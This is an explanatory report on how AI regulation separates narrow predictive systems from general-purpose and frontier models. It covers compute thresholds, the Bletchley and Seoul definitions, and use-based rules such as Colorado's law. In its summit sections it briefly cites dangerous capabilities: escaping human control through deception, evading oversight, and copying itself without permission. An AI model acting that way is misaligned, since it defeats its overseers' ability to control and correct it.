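# Traditional and frontier AI as regulatory categories, and why the frontier label keeps moving

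## What separates a narrow predictive system from a general-purpose model

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, supervisory guidance and standards that governments apply to AI systems and to the companies that build or use them. Some of these rules cover programs that make one kind of prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Since 2023 lawmakers have added rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. Governments adopted the term "frontier AI" for these models at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable ones at a given time. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, because a competitor has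 released a better one. Lawmakers disagree about whether rules should follow this changing label, use a fixed numerical threshold instead, or consider only what people use AI for.

### A credit score and a chatbot

When someone applies for a loan, the bank feeds a fixed list of facts from the applicant's credit file into a scoring model and gets back one number. US scores often range from 300 to 850, and according to Experian's *How Is Your Credit Score Calculated?*, a higher score means a lower risk for the lender. FICO, the company behind one of the two main US consumer scores, publishes the approximate weight of each group of inputs: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, 10% for new credit and 10% for the mix of credit types. Banks also build or buy their own models, including simple decision trees and neural networks.

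The bank decides what the model is for before anyone builds it. US supervisors consider this good practice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies, states that effective development begins with a clear statement of purpose. The purpose then determines the tests. Developers can hold some past borrowers out of the training data and compare the model's predictions with what those borrowers went on to do (out-of-sample testing), then repeat the comparison on borrowers from a different period (out-of-time testing). Validation, a critical review of the model's design and results, normally comes before first use. Once the model is in use, the bank keeps comparing predicted defaults with actual ones.

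A scoring model can still cause harm. The agencies warn that even a sound and accurate model carries high risk if it is misapplied, and a landlord who screens tenants by credit score is already using the score for something other than lending. But how well the model works is a well-defined question, and the bank can eventually answer it from repayment records.

Developers build a narrow AI system for one task or a small set of tasks, typically prediction or classification. "Narrow" refers to the range of tasks, regardless of how complicated the mathematics is.

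Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are general-purpose models. They accept any text, and usually images and files, and produce text, program code or commands that operate other software. The developer chooses the training data and tries to make the model refuse certain requests, but has only partial control over how people use it. Users and the companies that build the model into their own products decide many of its uses after release.

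A general-purpose model is harder to test than a narrow predictive system because nobody can list all the tasks it might perform. A developer can run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, but each benchmark tests only some of those tasks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) reported that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in July 2024, scored 89.0% on a set of short programming exercises and 51.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

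The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran into this problem with medical devices that contain generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or sound. Device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports the agency's worry that a generative device can receive and produce too many different things for any workable sample to cover. The FDA is considering an approach loosely inspired by how human clinicians earn their credentials, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It would examine the finished device as patients or doctors will encounter it, rather than the underlying model alone. The law firm Covington (2026) reads the FDA's paper as keeping the familiar standard of evidence while expecting that standard to be difficult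 to apply. The approach would restore some of what makes a credit score testable, because a product built on a general-purpose model can have a specific purpose to test against even though the model itself does not.

### The legal definition and its vague edges

The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose AI models mainly by their breadth. Under Article 3(63), reproduced on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *General-purpose AI models*, such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the developer puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

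Article 3(63) contains no number, so "significant" and "wide range" call for judgement. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, give some help. The law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *EU AI Act* points to Recital 98, which treats a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. *Recital 99* gives large generative models as the typical example.

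"Foundation model" is an older, looser term for roughly the same thing as "general-purpose model," and US state laws use it. The Llama Team describes foundation models as general models of language, vision, speech or other kinds of data, designed to support a large variety of AI tasks. Frontier models, in the usual sense, are the most advanced general-purpose models, and most of the others are far less advanced.

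### How training produces generality

A bank trains its scoring model on records labeled by whether the borrower repaid. The label determines the task, and the finished model can do nothing else. Developers of general-purpose models start without such a task.

In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, developers break an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next token. The correct answers come from the text itself, which is what the EU definition means by self-supervision. About half of the tokens in Llama 3's training mix corresponded to general knowledge, a quarter to mathematics and reasoning, 17% to code and 8% to multilingual text. To predict all of this well, the model has to encode a good deal of grammar, fact and programming convention, which is the source of its generality.

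A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining, turns it into an assistant. In each of several rounds, Meta's engineers trained the model on examples of good responses, then used human preferences between competing answers to make it favor the kind people preferred. During post-training, they also added safety measures and taught the model to use tools such as search.

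Meta then published the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. This made it an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Meta attached a licence, but it released both the post-trained version and the pretrained one, which lacks the safety measures added later. People can also train either version further. The developer of an open-weight model therefore gives up most of its practical control over how people use it, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can monitor requests and cut off a customer.

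Developers can also pass abilities from one model to another through distillation, in which they train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Harned notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the student may lose only a little of the teacher's performance. Meta did something similar when it used its 405-billion-parameter flagship Llama model to improve the smaller ones during post-training.

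### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

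Llama 3.1 405B is no longer among the leading models, but Meta published the figures used in the formula, which many developers of newer models do not disclose. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported. For OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists nearly the same figure, 3.14 × 10^23.

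Now take a scoring model with 50 variables and one parameter for each, fitted in 100 passes over a million loan records. Each record plays the part of a token, so the sum is 6 × 50 × 1,000,000 × 100, or 3 × 10^10 FLOP. (For so simple a model the factor of six is probably a little high, which hardly matters here.)

| Model | Parameters | Training data processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
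| Scoring model (illustrative) | 50 | 100 million record readings | 3 × 10^10 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Training Llama took more than a quadrillion times as much computation as fitting the scoring model. A computer performing ten billion operations a second would fit the scoring model in three seconds but would need about 120 million years to train Llama. Any plausible compute threshold would separate the two, and the legal thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York, are far above anything a bank needs for credit scoring.

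Among general-purpose models, a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Qwen3-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but its training took slightly more compute because Alibaba used 120 times as many tokens. The compute figure for Qwen3-1.7B comes from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters in the formula. The formula covers the parameters and tokens of one training run, so the estimate for a model distilled from another leaves out the compute used for the teacher model.

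### Who calls AI "traditional"

Financial and health supervisors need a term for predictive systems such as credit scoring, though people who work on frontier models rarely do. The supervisors have overseen such software for years and now have to say which of their expectations also apply to chatbots and agents. Northeastern University's *Decoding AI* describes credit scoring and fraud detection as classic machine-learning applications that financial institutions have relied on for decades.

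*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, applies "traditional AI and machine learning" to systems that learn from data to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its examples include banks' use of traditional AI in credit risk and fraud detection. It contrasts these systems with large language models, generative AI and agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks on its own. In the accompanying press release, the Financial Stability Board (2026) also distinguished frontier models, stating that it had not developed the practices to address recent risks from these models, though some of the practices would help.

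In a footnote to its April 2026 guidance, the US Federal Reserve limits the guidance to "traditional statistical and quantitative models" and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, a speech as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, explained that supervisors had over time stretched the earlier guidance beyond its original purpose. The exclusion leaves banks with more specific advice for their oldest kind of model than for their newest. Even that advice is not binding, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the regulator of national banks adopted the same text, confirms that banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models in that bulletin, and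 it plans to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, and MedTech Dive reports that most of them contain no generative AI. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a note from the law firm Hall Render, describes the agency's earlier work as largely about predictive or adaptive machine learning. On its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA contrasts generative devices with "traditional software and AI-enabled medical devices", and says the paper is for discussion only and sets no policy.

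"Traditional AI" is thus seldom a category in a statute. It usually means whatever falls outside someone's definition of the newer kind of AI, so its meaning changes with that definition. For the Fed, the newer kind is generative and agentic AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, written just after the 2023 summit, instead contrasts "traditional AI systems" with frontier AI. A small open-weight chatbot is generative, so the Fed's guidance does not cover it, but it was never at the frontier either, since it was trained with perhaps a two-hundredth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute. Many models in use are of this kind, and they fit neither category if all AI is divided into "traditional" and "frontier".

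### Use, model or company

A legislature regulating AI can attach legal duties to a use, such as lending or hiring; a model, identified by its abilities or training compute; or a company, identified by its size or revenue. This choice matters little when a large bank builds a scoring model for its own loans, because the bank develops the model, decides how to use it and is responsible for the result.

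Suppose instead that the bank builds a loan-assessment assistant on a general-purpose model from an outside developer. A rule about lending applies to the bank, which makes the credit decision but may know little about the underlying model. The Fed acknowledges in its guidance that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology, but still expects banks to validate vendor products. A rule about models applies to the developer, even if it doesn't know about the loan assistant. The EU has such rules for the general-purpose models it considers most risky. According to the European Commission, the developer's duties include evaluating the model, mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. A rule about companies applies to the developer only if the developer is big enough, as with the US state laws that reserve their heavier duties for frontier developers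 with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller firm with an equally capable model would be exempt from those duties.

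## How the Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI, and what its wording leaves open

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint statement on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Britain was hosting the first global summit on the subject. New Zealand joined the statement a year later. Most of the statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is about AI in general, including its uses in health and education and its risks to privacy and fairness. It defines frontier AI in one sentence, in a paragraph about safety. The signatories were worried about deliberate misuse and about models that do not do what people intend, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they thought the harm could be catastrophic.

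### The definition, clause by clause

The definition begins with "highly capable general-purpose AI models", among which the signatories counted foundation models, and it covers only those able to do many different kinds of work. This rules out a credit-scoring model. The signatories gave no measure for "highly capable", but one is hardly needed because the comparison at the end of the sentence sets a higher bar. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, shows how British officials understood the breadth requirement. It counts the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as frontier AI, but not AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) or DALL·E 3 (which makes pictures from written descriptions). These three systems were powerful but could not perform as wide a variety of tasks.

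The signatories then added, between dashes, "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The British government's own definition, set out before the summit in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had no such clause. It covered only highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Officials also wanted to discuss dangerous narrow systems at Bletchley, because they could not know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and they thought general AI might use narrow AI as a tool. But they listed those systems alongside frontier AI in the summit's scope, whereas the Declaration included them in its definition of frontier AI.

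The declaration's inclusion of "relevant" narrow AI is hard to apply, partly because the signatories did not explain what a system must be relevant to. The wording might cover a scoring model that harms borrowers by wrongly turning them down, but the sentences that follow, on cybersecurity and biotechnology, suggest that the drafters had something more dangerous in mind. It is also unclear whether narrow AI has to match the capabilities of the most advanced models. Consider a program that only designs toxic molecules. If the comparison applies, someone must decide which capabilities to compare, because the program may beat every chatbot at this task but be unable to write a sentence. If the comparison does not apply, the program counts as frontier AI simply because it is harmful, even if its methods are ten years old.

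Under the declaration, general-purpose models count as frontier AI if they "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The signatories did not say how many models belong to the "most advanced", or how to combine different abilities into one comparison. One model may be better than another at coding but worse at medicine. Dozens of models might qualify if matching the leaders in one skill is enough, but perhaps only one or two if a model has to match them in every skill, and possibly none when different companies lead in different skills.

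Toby Shevlane and colleagues had already tried to deal with this earlier in 2023, in a paper on testing models for extreme risks. Their definition, quoted in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), covers models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", provided that they also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Unlike the Bletchley definition, it gives a rough way to combine abilities ("average") and allows a margin ("close to").

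### Two readings of "today's"

The Declaration is dated November 2023, so "today's most advanced models" could mean the best models at that time, which would keep the threshold fixed. If "today" instead means whenever someone applies the definition, the threshold rises with each better model.

A little notation shows how the readings are related. Pretend that a single number c(m) measures the overall capability of a model m, and let B(t) be the level of the most advanced models at time t. Then m is a frontier model at time t if:

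- dated reading: c(m) ≥ B(November 2023)
- floating reading: c(m) ≥ B(t)

These conditions were identical on the day of the summit. As long as B(t) rises, every model that meets the floating condition at a later date also meets the dated one, but many meet only the dated one. The dated class can only grow, while models drop out of the floating class when others overtake them.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the British officials used it as an example of what frontier companies build. It was a frontier model in November 2023 on either reading. It will always be one on the dated reading, but on the floating reading it stopped being one when newer models clearly surpassed it, and by December 2026 it was far behind.

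Suppose a developer releases a small open-weight model in 2026 that is as capable overall as GPT-4 was. It is a frontier model under the dated reading, even if it can run on a laptop, but not under the floating reading. If it equals GPT-4 only at programming, it is still excluded under the floating reading, but its status under the dated reading is unclear because the signatories did not say whether one ability is enough.

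| Model | Dated reading | Floating reading, November 2023 | Floating reading, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Frontier | Frontier | Not frontier |
| Small open-weight model from 2026, equal to GPT-4 overall | Frontier | Did not exist | Not frontier |
| Small open-weight model from 2026, equal to GPT-4 only at programming | Unclear | Did not exist | Not frontier |
| Strongest general-purpose model of December 2026 | Frontier | Did not exist | Frontier |

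Both readings have awkward results. The Declaration's signatories held that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing and other measures. On the dated reading, that responsibility would eventually fall on a university group training a modest model. On the floating reading, OpenAI's special responsibility for GPT-4 would lapse once other models overtook it, although GPT-4 itself would be no safer than before. (The signatories also wanted developers of all kinds to consider safety throughout a system's life, so some responsibility would remain.)

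The floating reading fits the rest of the record better. The UK government told participants that it was working to identify where the frontier was and where it might move in future, which would make little sense if the frontier were fixed at the level of November 2023. The signatories also planned to update their understanding of the risks as capabilities increased. People at the time expected rapid change. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, said in September 2023 that he expected the company to train, within 18 months, models 100 times larger than the most advanced ones.

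The dated reading also has some support, from the word "exceed" as well as from the literal sense of "today's" in a dated document. On this reading, "exceed" has an obvious purpose, which is to cover the successors of the 2023 models. On the floating reading, no model already on the market can exceed the most advanced ones, since the best model is itself one of them, so "exceed" matters only for models that are still in development or just coming out.

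Nobody at Bletchley needed to settle the question, because officials were concerned about the next, more powerful models, which both readings cover. The readings differ over old models and small ones, which mattered much less in 2023 than three years later.

### An earlier definition based on danger

In July 2023, four months before the summit, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks, AI companies and a law firm proposed a definition of frontier models that did not compare them with other models. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and escaping human control through deception. They chose "could have" because many of the precautions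 they recommended, such as assessing risks before training, have to start before anyone knows what a model can do.

In 2023, GPT-4 was a frontier model under the British government's definition but apparently not yet under Anderljung and colleagues' definition. They judged that no model deployed at the time appeared to have capabilities dangerous enough to qualify, and they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

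They too called frontier AI a "dynamic category", but a model leaves their category if society improves its defences or researchers learn that the risk is smaller than they had feared, not because a competitor releases a better model. They also excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, on the grounds that more targeted laws should deal with them, so the Declaration's narrow-AI clause contradicts their approach.

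A danger-based definition requires someone to estimate how dangerous a model is before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some of the co-authors therefore preferred to define frontier development by its aim of producing new and broad capabilities. They suggested that in practice this could mean any model trained with more compute than the systems already deployed. Like the definition governments adopted at Bletchley, this compares a model with the state of the art, but it uses a quantity developers can measure.

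In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues looked for a definition precise enough for binding rules. One option covered all foundation models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, which they estimated would cost around $100 million or more. Developers can work out before training whether a model will cross that threshold. But algorithms improve each year, so the same compute produces more capable models, and those below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a formula could lower the threshold over time, much as US laws adjust sums of money for inflation.

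Another option was to find the most capable model that developers had shown to be safe and regulate only models likely to surpass it. This line would also move, but only when someone produced evidence that a stronger model was safe. The authors saw a problem with this option too, because a new model could be smaller and trained on less data than the safe one but still be more dangerous if its developers used a better algorithm.

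They recommended none of these options, and conceded that their own definition was "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes".

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others joined later. The commitments, as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, define frontier AI almost exactly as the British government had. But they cover "models or systems" instead of only models, and compare them with "the most advanced models" instead of "today's most advanced models". They also leave out the narrow AI that governments had added at Bletchley.

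Without "today's", there is much less reason to tie the definition to the date it was written, because "the most advanced models" naturally means the most advanced at the time in question. It is not clear that the companies dropped the word for this reason, but dropping it lets the set of models covered change as the technology advances.

This matters because the companies promised much more than governments had at Bletchley. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They also stated that "models" and "systems" in the commitments meant only frontier ones. The companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, but a model may stop being a frontier model long before people stop using it. Read literally, the promises would then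 no longer apply to it. The wording allows this reading, though a company could hardly defend it if an old model caused a disaster.

The governments at Seoul did not define frontier AI. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, which the Australian government published with the declaration. China signed neither. The ministers twice wrote of "current and frontier AI", which suggests that they placed the frontier beyond the models then in use. That is closer to how Anderljung and colleagues had used the term.

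The ministers also focused more on dangerous abilities than on how models ranked against each other. They singled out models that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify which capabilities could pose severe risks, and at what level, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

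The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contains no such proposals and does not use the word "frontier". It is mainly about wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in cooperation on safety, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

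Both returned to endorse the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which China also endorsed. This declaration does not use the word "frontier" either. The copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade lists 89 countries and international organisations as endorsing it. They agreed on principles such as affordable access to computing resources, training for workers and "secure and trusted AI". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) criticised the declaration for not addressing the fact that a handful of countries and companies hold the computing power, data and expertise needed to build frontier models. An essay in Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, traces how discussion at the summits moved from existential risk at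 Bletchley to the New Delhi theme of security and trust.

"Frontier" still appears in the title of a separate set of company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, "leading frontier AI companies" and Indian developers such as Sarvam agreed to improve understanding of how people use AI and to test models in more languages and settings. These aims have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the word here mostly identifies a group of leading companies.

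### Why the wording works in a declaration and not in a statute

None of these texts is legally binding, though Britain, as chair, called the Bletchley Declaration "a landmark agreement" in the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) records that, two days before the summit opened, EU governments approved its communiqué under the heading "non-binding instruments". The Council's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) reports that the European Commission classed the governments' texts from Seoul the same way, and another *End of Written Procedure* (2025) uses an abbreviation of the same term for the Paris statement. Fortune also describes the New Delhi declaration as non-binding, and the companies' commitments are voluntary.

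In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", but they do not promise to regulate frontier AI. The declaration expressly allows each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, so even a government that endorsed the definition is free to use another one at home.

A vague definition is useful in a text of this kind. The governments needed to agree on what they would study and discuss together, and almost everyone could name the models they had in mind. A more exact definition would have forced the United States, China and the EU to negotiate over which companies it covered, for little gain, since it would have placed no obligations on any company. Defining frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models also keeps the definition from going out of date, at least on the floating reading.

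A statute imposes duties and penalties, so a company has to be able to tell whether it is covered. Anderljung and colleagues say a legal definition should cover what needs regulating and nothing else. They also want it to be precise, easy to apply, understandable to people without expert knowledge, and able to accommodate technical progress. For frontier AI, they add that a developer should be able to tell before training whether the rules will cover a planned model.

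The Bletchley definition is fairly easy to understand, and on the floating reading it keeps up with technical progress. But it is imprecise, and it gives developers little advance notice of whether their models will be covered. For example, a company might start a six-month training run expecting to match the best model available, and a competitor might release a much better one in the fifth month. On the floating reading, the company's finished model may no longer be a frontier model, although the company has changed nothing. The dated reading avoids this uncertainty, but regulators would have to compare every new model with those of November 2023, using whatever test results survived after developers withdrew the older models.

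Judges and regulators often have to interpret vague terms in law, as Anderljung and colleagues point out. A legislature could write "the most advanced models" into a statute if it also gave a regulator the power to decide which models those are and gave companies a way to challenge the decision. The governments at Bletchley appointed nobody to decide which models qualified. Legislators in the EU, California and New York, who wanted binding rules, later added compute thresholds, although the EU's AI Act also contains similar relative wording.

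## The case for regulating uses rather than models

The vagueness of "most advanced models" is a problem only if a legislature wants to regulate models. The legislature can instead write rules for hiring, lending or public benefits that apply to whatever software an employer, bank or government office uses. Supporters of this approach argue that a model harms nobody until someone uses it, and that whoever uses it is best placed to see what could go wrong because, for example, a bank knows its borrowers and the developer of a general-purpose model does not.

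A rule about lending also covers new models without amendment. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 predates all the AI that banks now use, but it still forbids lenders to discriminate, whether a refusal comes from a loan officer, a scoring model or a chatbot.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a technical reason for regulating uses rather than models. They describe an attacker who collects personal details from social media, picks out a company employee and has a model write that person a convincing email. No single step is malicious, and the model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or for stealing a password. A developer who tries to prevent such misuse will either block a lot of legitimate writing or fail to stop the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think regulators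 are right to focus on use rather than development, though they support some duties on developers, such as transparency.

Rules about models can also miss the products people use. Sexton points out that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork are agentic systems built around models, with risks of their own that model-level rules will not cover.

### Two failures in public benefits

Two of the best-known failures of automated decision-making happened in welfare offices, and neither involved anything close to a frontier model.

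Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Where officials lacked fortnightly records, their software took the person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. A shop worker might earn A$26,000 in six months, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other six. Averaging would assign the worker A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the worker would seem to have claimed too much while unemployed, even if every report was accurate. The government then left it to the worker to prove the debt wrong. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

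Robodebt used no machine learning. Its central calculation was a division by 26, and the damage came from officials who treated the result as proof of a debt.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal partly involved AI. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications by risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. By a common estimate, officials wrongly pursued about 26,000 parents, often over small paperwork errors, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model affected which files staff opened, but officials decided to reclaim the money under a very strict reading of the law, and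 had begun doing so before the model existed.

No compute threshold would have covered either system. Many use-based AI laws could also miss Robodebt, because they begin by defining the technology. The EU's AI Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. US bank supervisors' definition of "model" excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic, rule-based software, according to the OCC. Colorado's definition is broader and would probably cover Robodebt's division by 26. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make or assist a decision about an individual.

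A great deal of documented AI harm required no frontier model, whether the system behind it was predictive or generative. Supporters of use-based rules often make the stronger claim that most documented harm comes from ordinary predictive systems, but this is hard to establish. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in Scientific American, lists wrongful arrests and housing discrimination, but also defamation and deepfake pornography, which come largely from generative models. There is also no reliable count. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, draws on news reports and so reflects what journalists choose to cover.

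### How the current rules work

The simplest use-based rule punishes the person who does the harm. Sexton cites the US Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent and places no restrictions on the software used to make them. Most newer laws instead impose duties on organisations before any harm occurs.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives employment screening, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure as examples. A system generally falls on the list because of what its provider intends it for, regardless of its size. AI can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a car. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system meets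 the Act's requirements.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU legislators explained in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would assess them. When the amendment appeared in July, the European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Better models do not make a list of uses obsolete, but it takes years to work out what adequate accuracy or oversight means for a CV filter, an exam grader and a credit score.

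In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It relies instead on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it.

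Colorado's new rules cover decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. They apply when software "materially influences" such a decision, which means its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The state attorney general enforces the rules. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the company gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue. Individuals gain no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

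California's privacy agency has written rules for automated decisions about jobs, lending, housing, education and health care, which businesses must follow from January 2027. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado groups them with Colorado's as rules about how people use a system rather than how they build it. Businesses must notify people beforehand and, with exceptions, let them opt out. But California's rules cover only software that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands a tool's scores, properly weighs them against other information and is free to overrule them, the tool falls outside California's rules, but Colorado's still apply if the scores affect who gets the job.

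The model-risk guidance that US bank supervisors issued in April 2026 is only partly use-based, because it excludes generative and agentic AI. It covers a conventional statistical model that a bank uses to refuse a loan but not a large language model used for the same purpose, although the consequences for the borrower are identical. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. The guidance is also mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Guidance tied to a use can last longer. The credit-scoring guidance that the OCC withdrew at the same time had been in place for almost 30 years.

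| Rules | Trigger | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, assessment | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado | Output that materially influences a listed decision | Notice, explanation after a refusal, human review | Due on 1 January 2027 |
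| California | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a listed decision | Notice, opt-out with exceptions | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| US bank guidance | A bank's statistical or quantitative model, except generative or agentic AI | None that bind | In effect since April 2026 |

None of the three binding sets of duties in the table applies yet. For now, people who lose a job or a loan because of an automated decision must rely mostly on older laws against discrimination and on privacy law.

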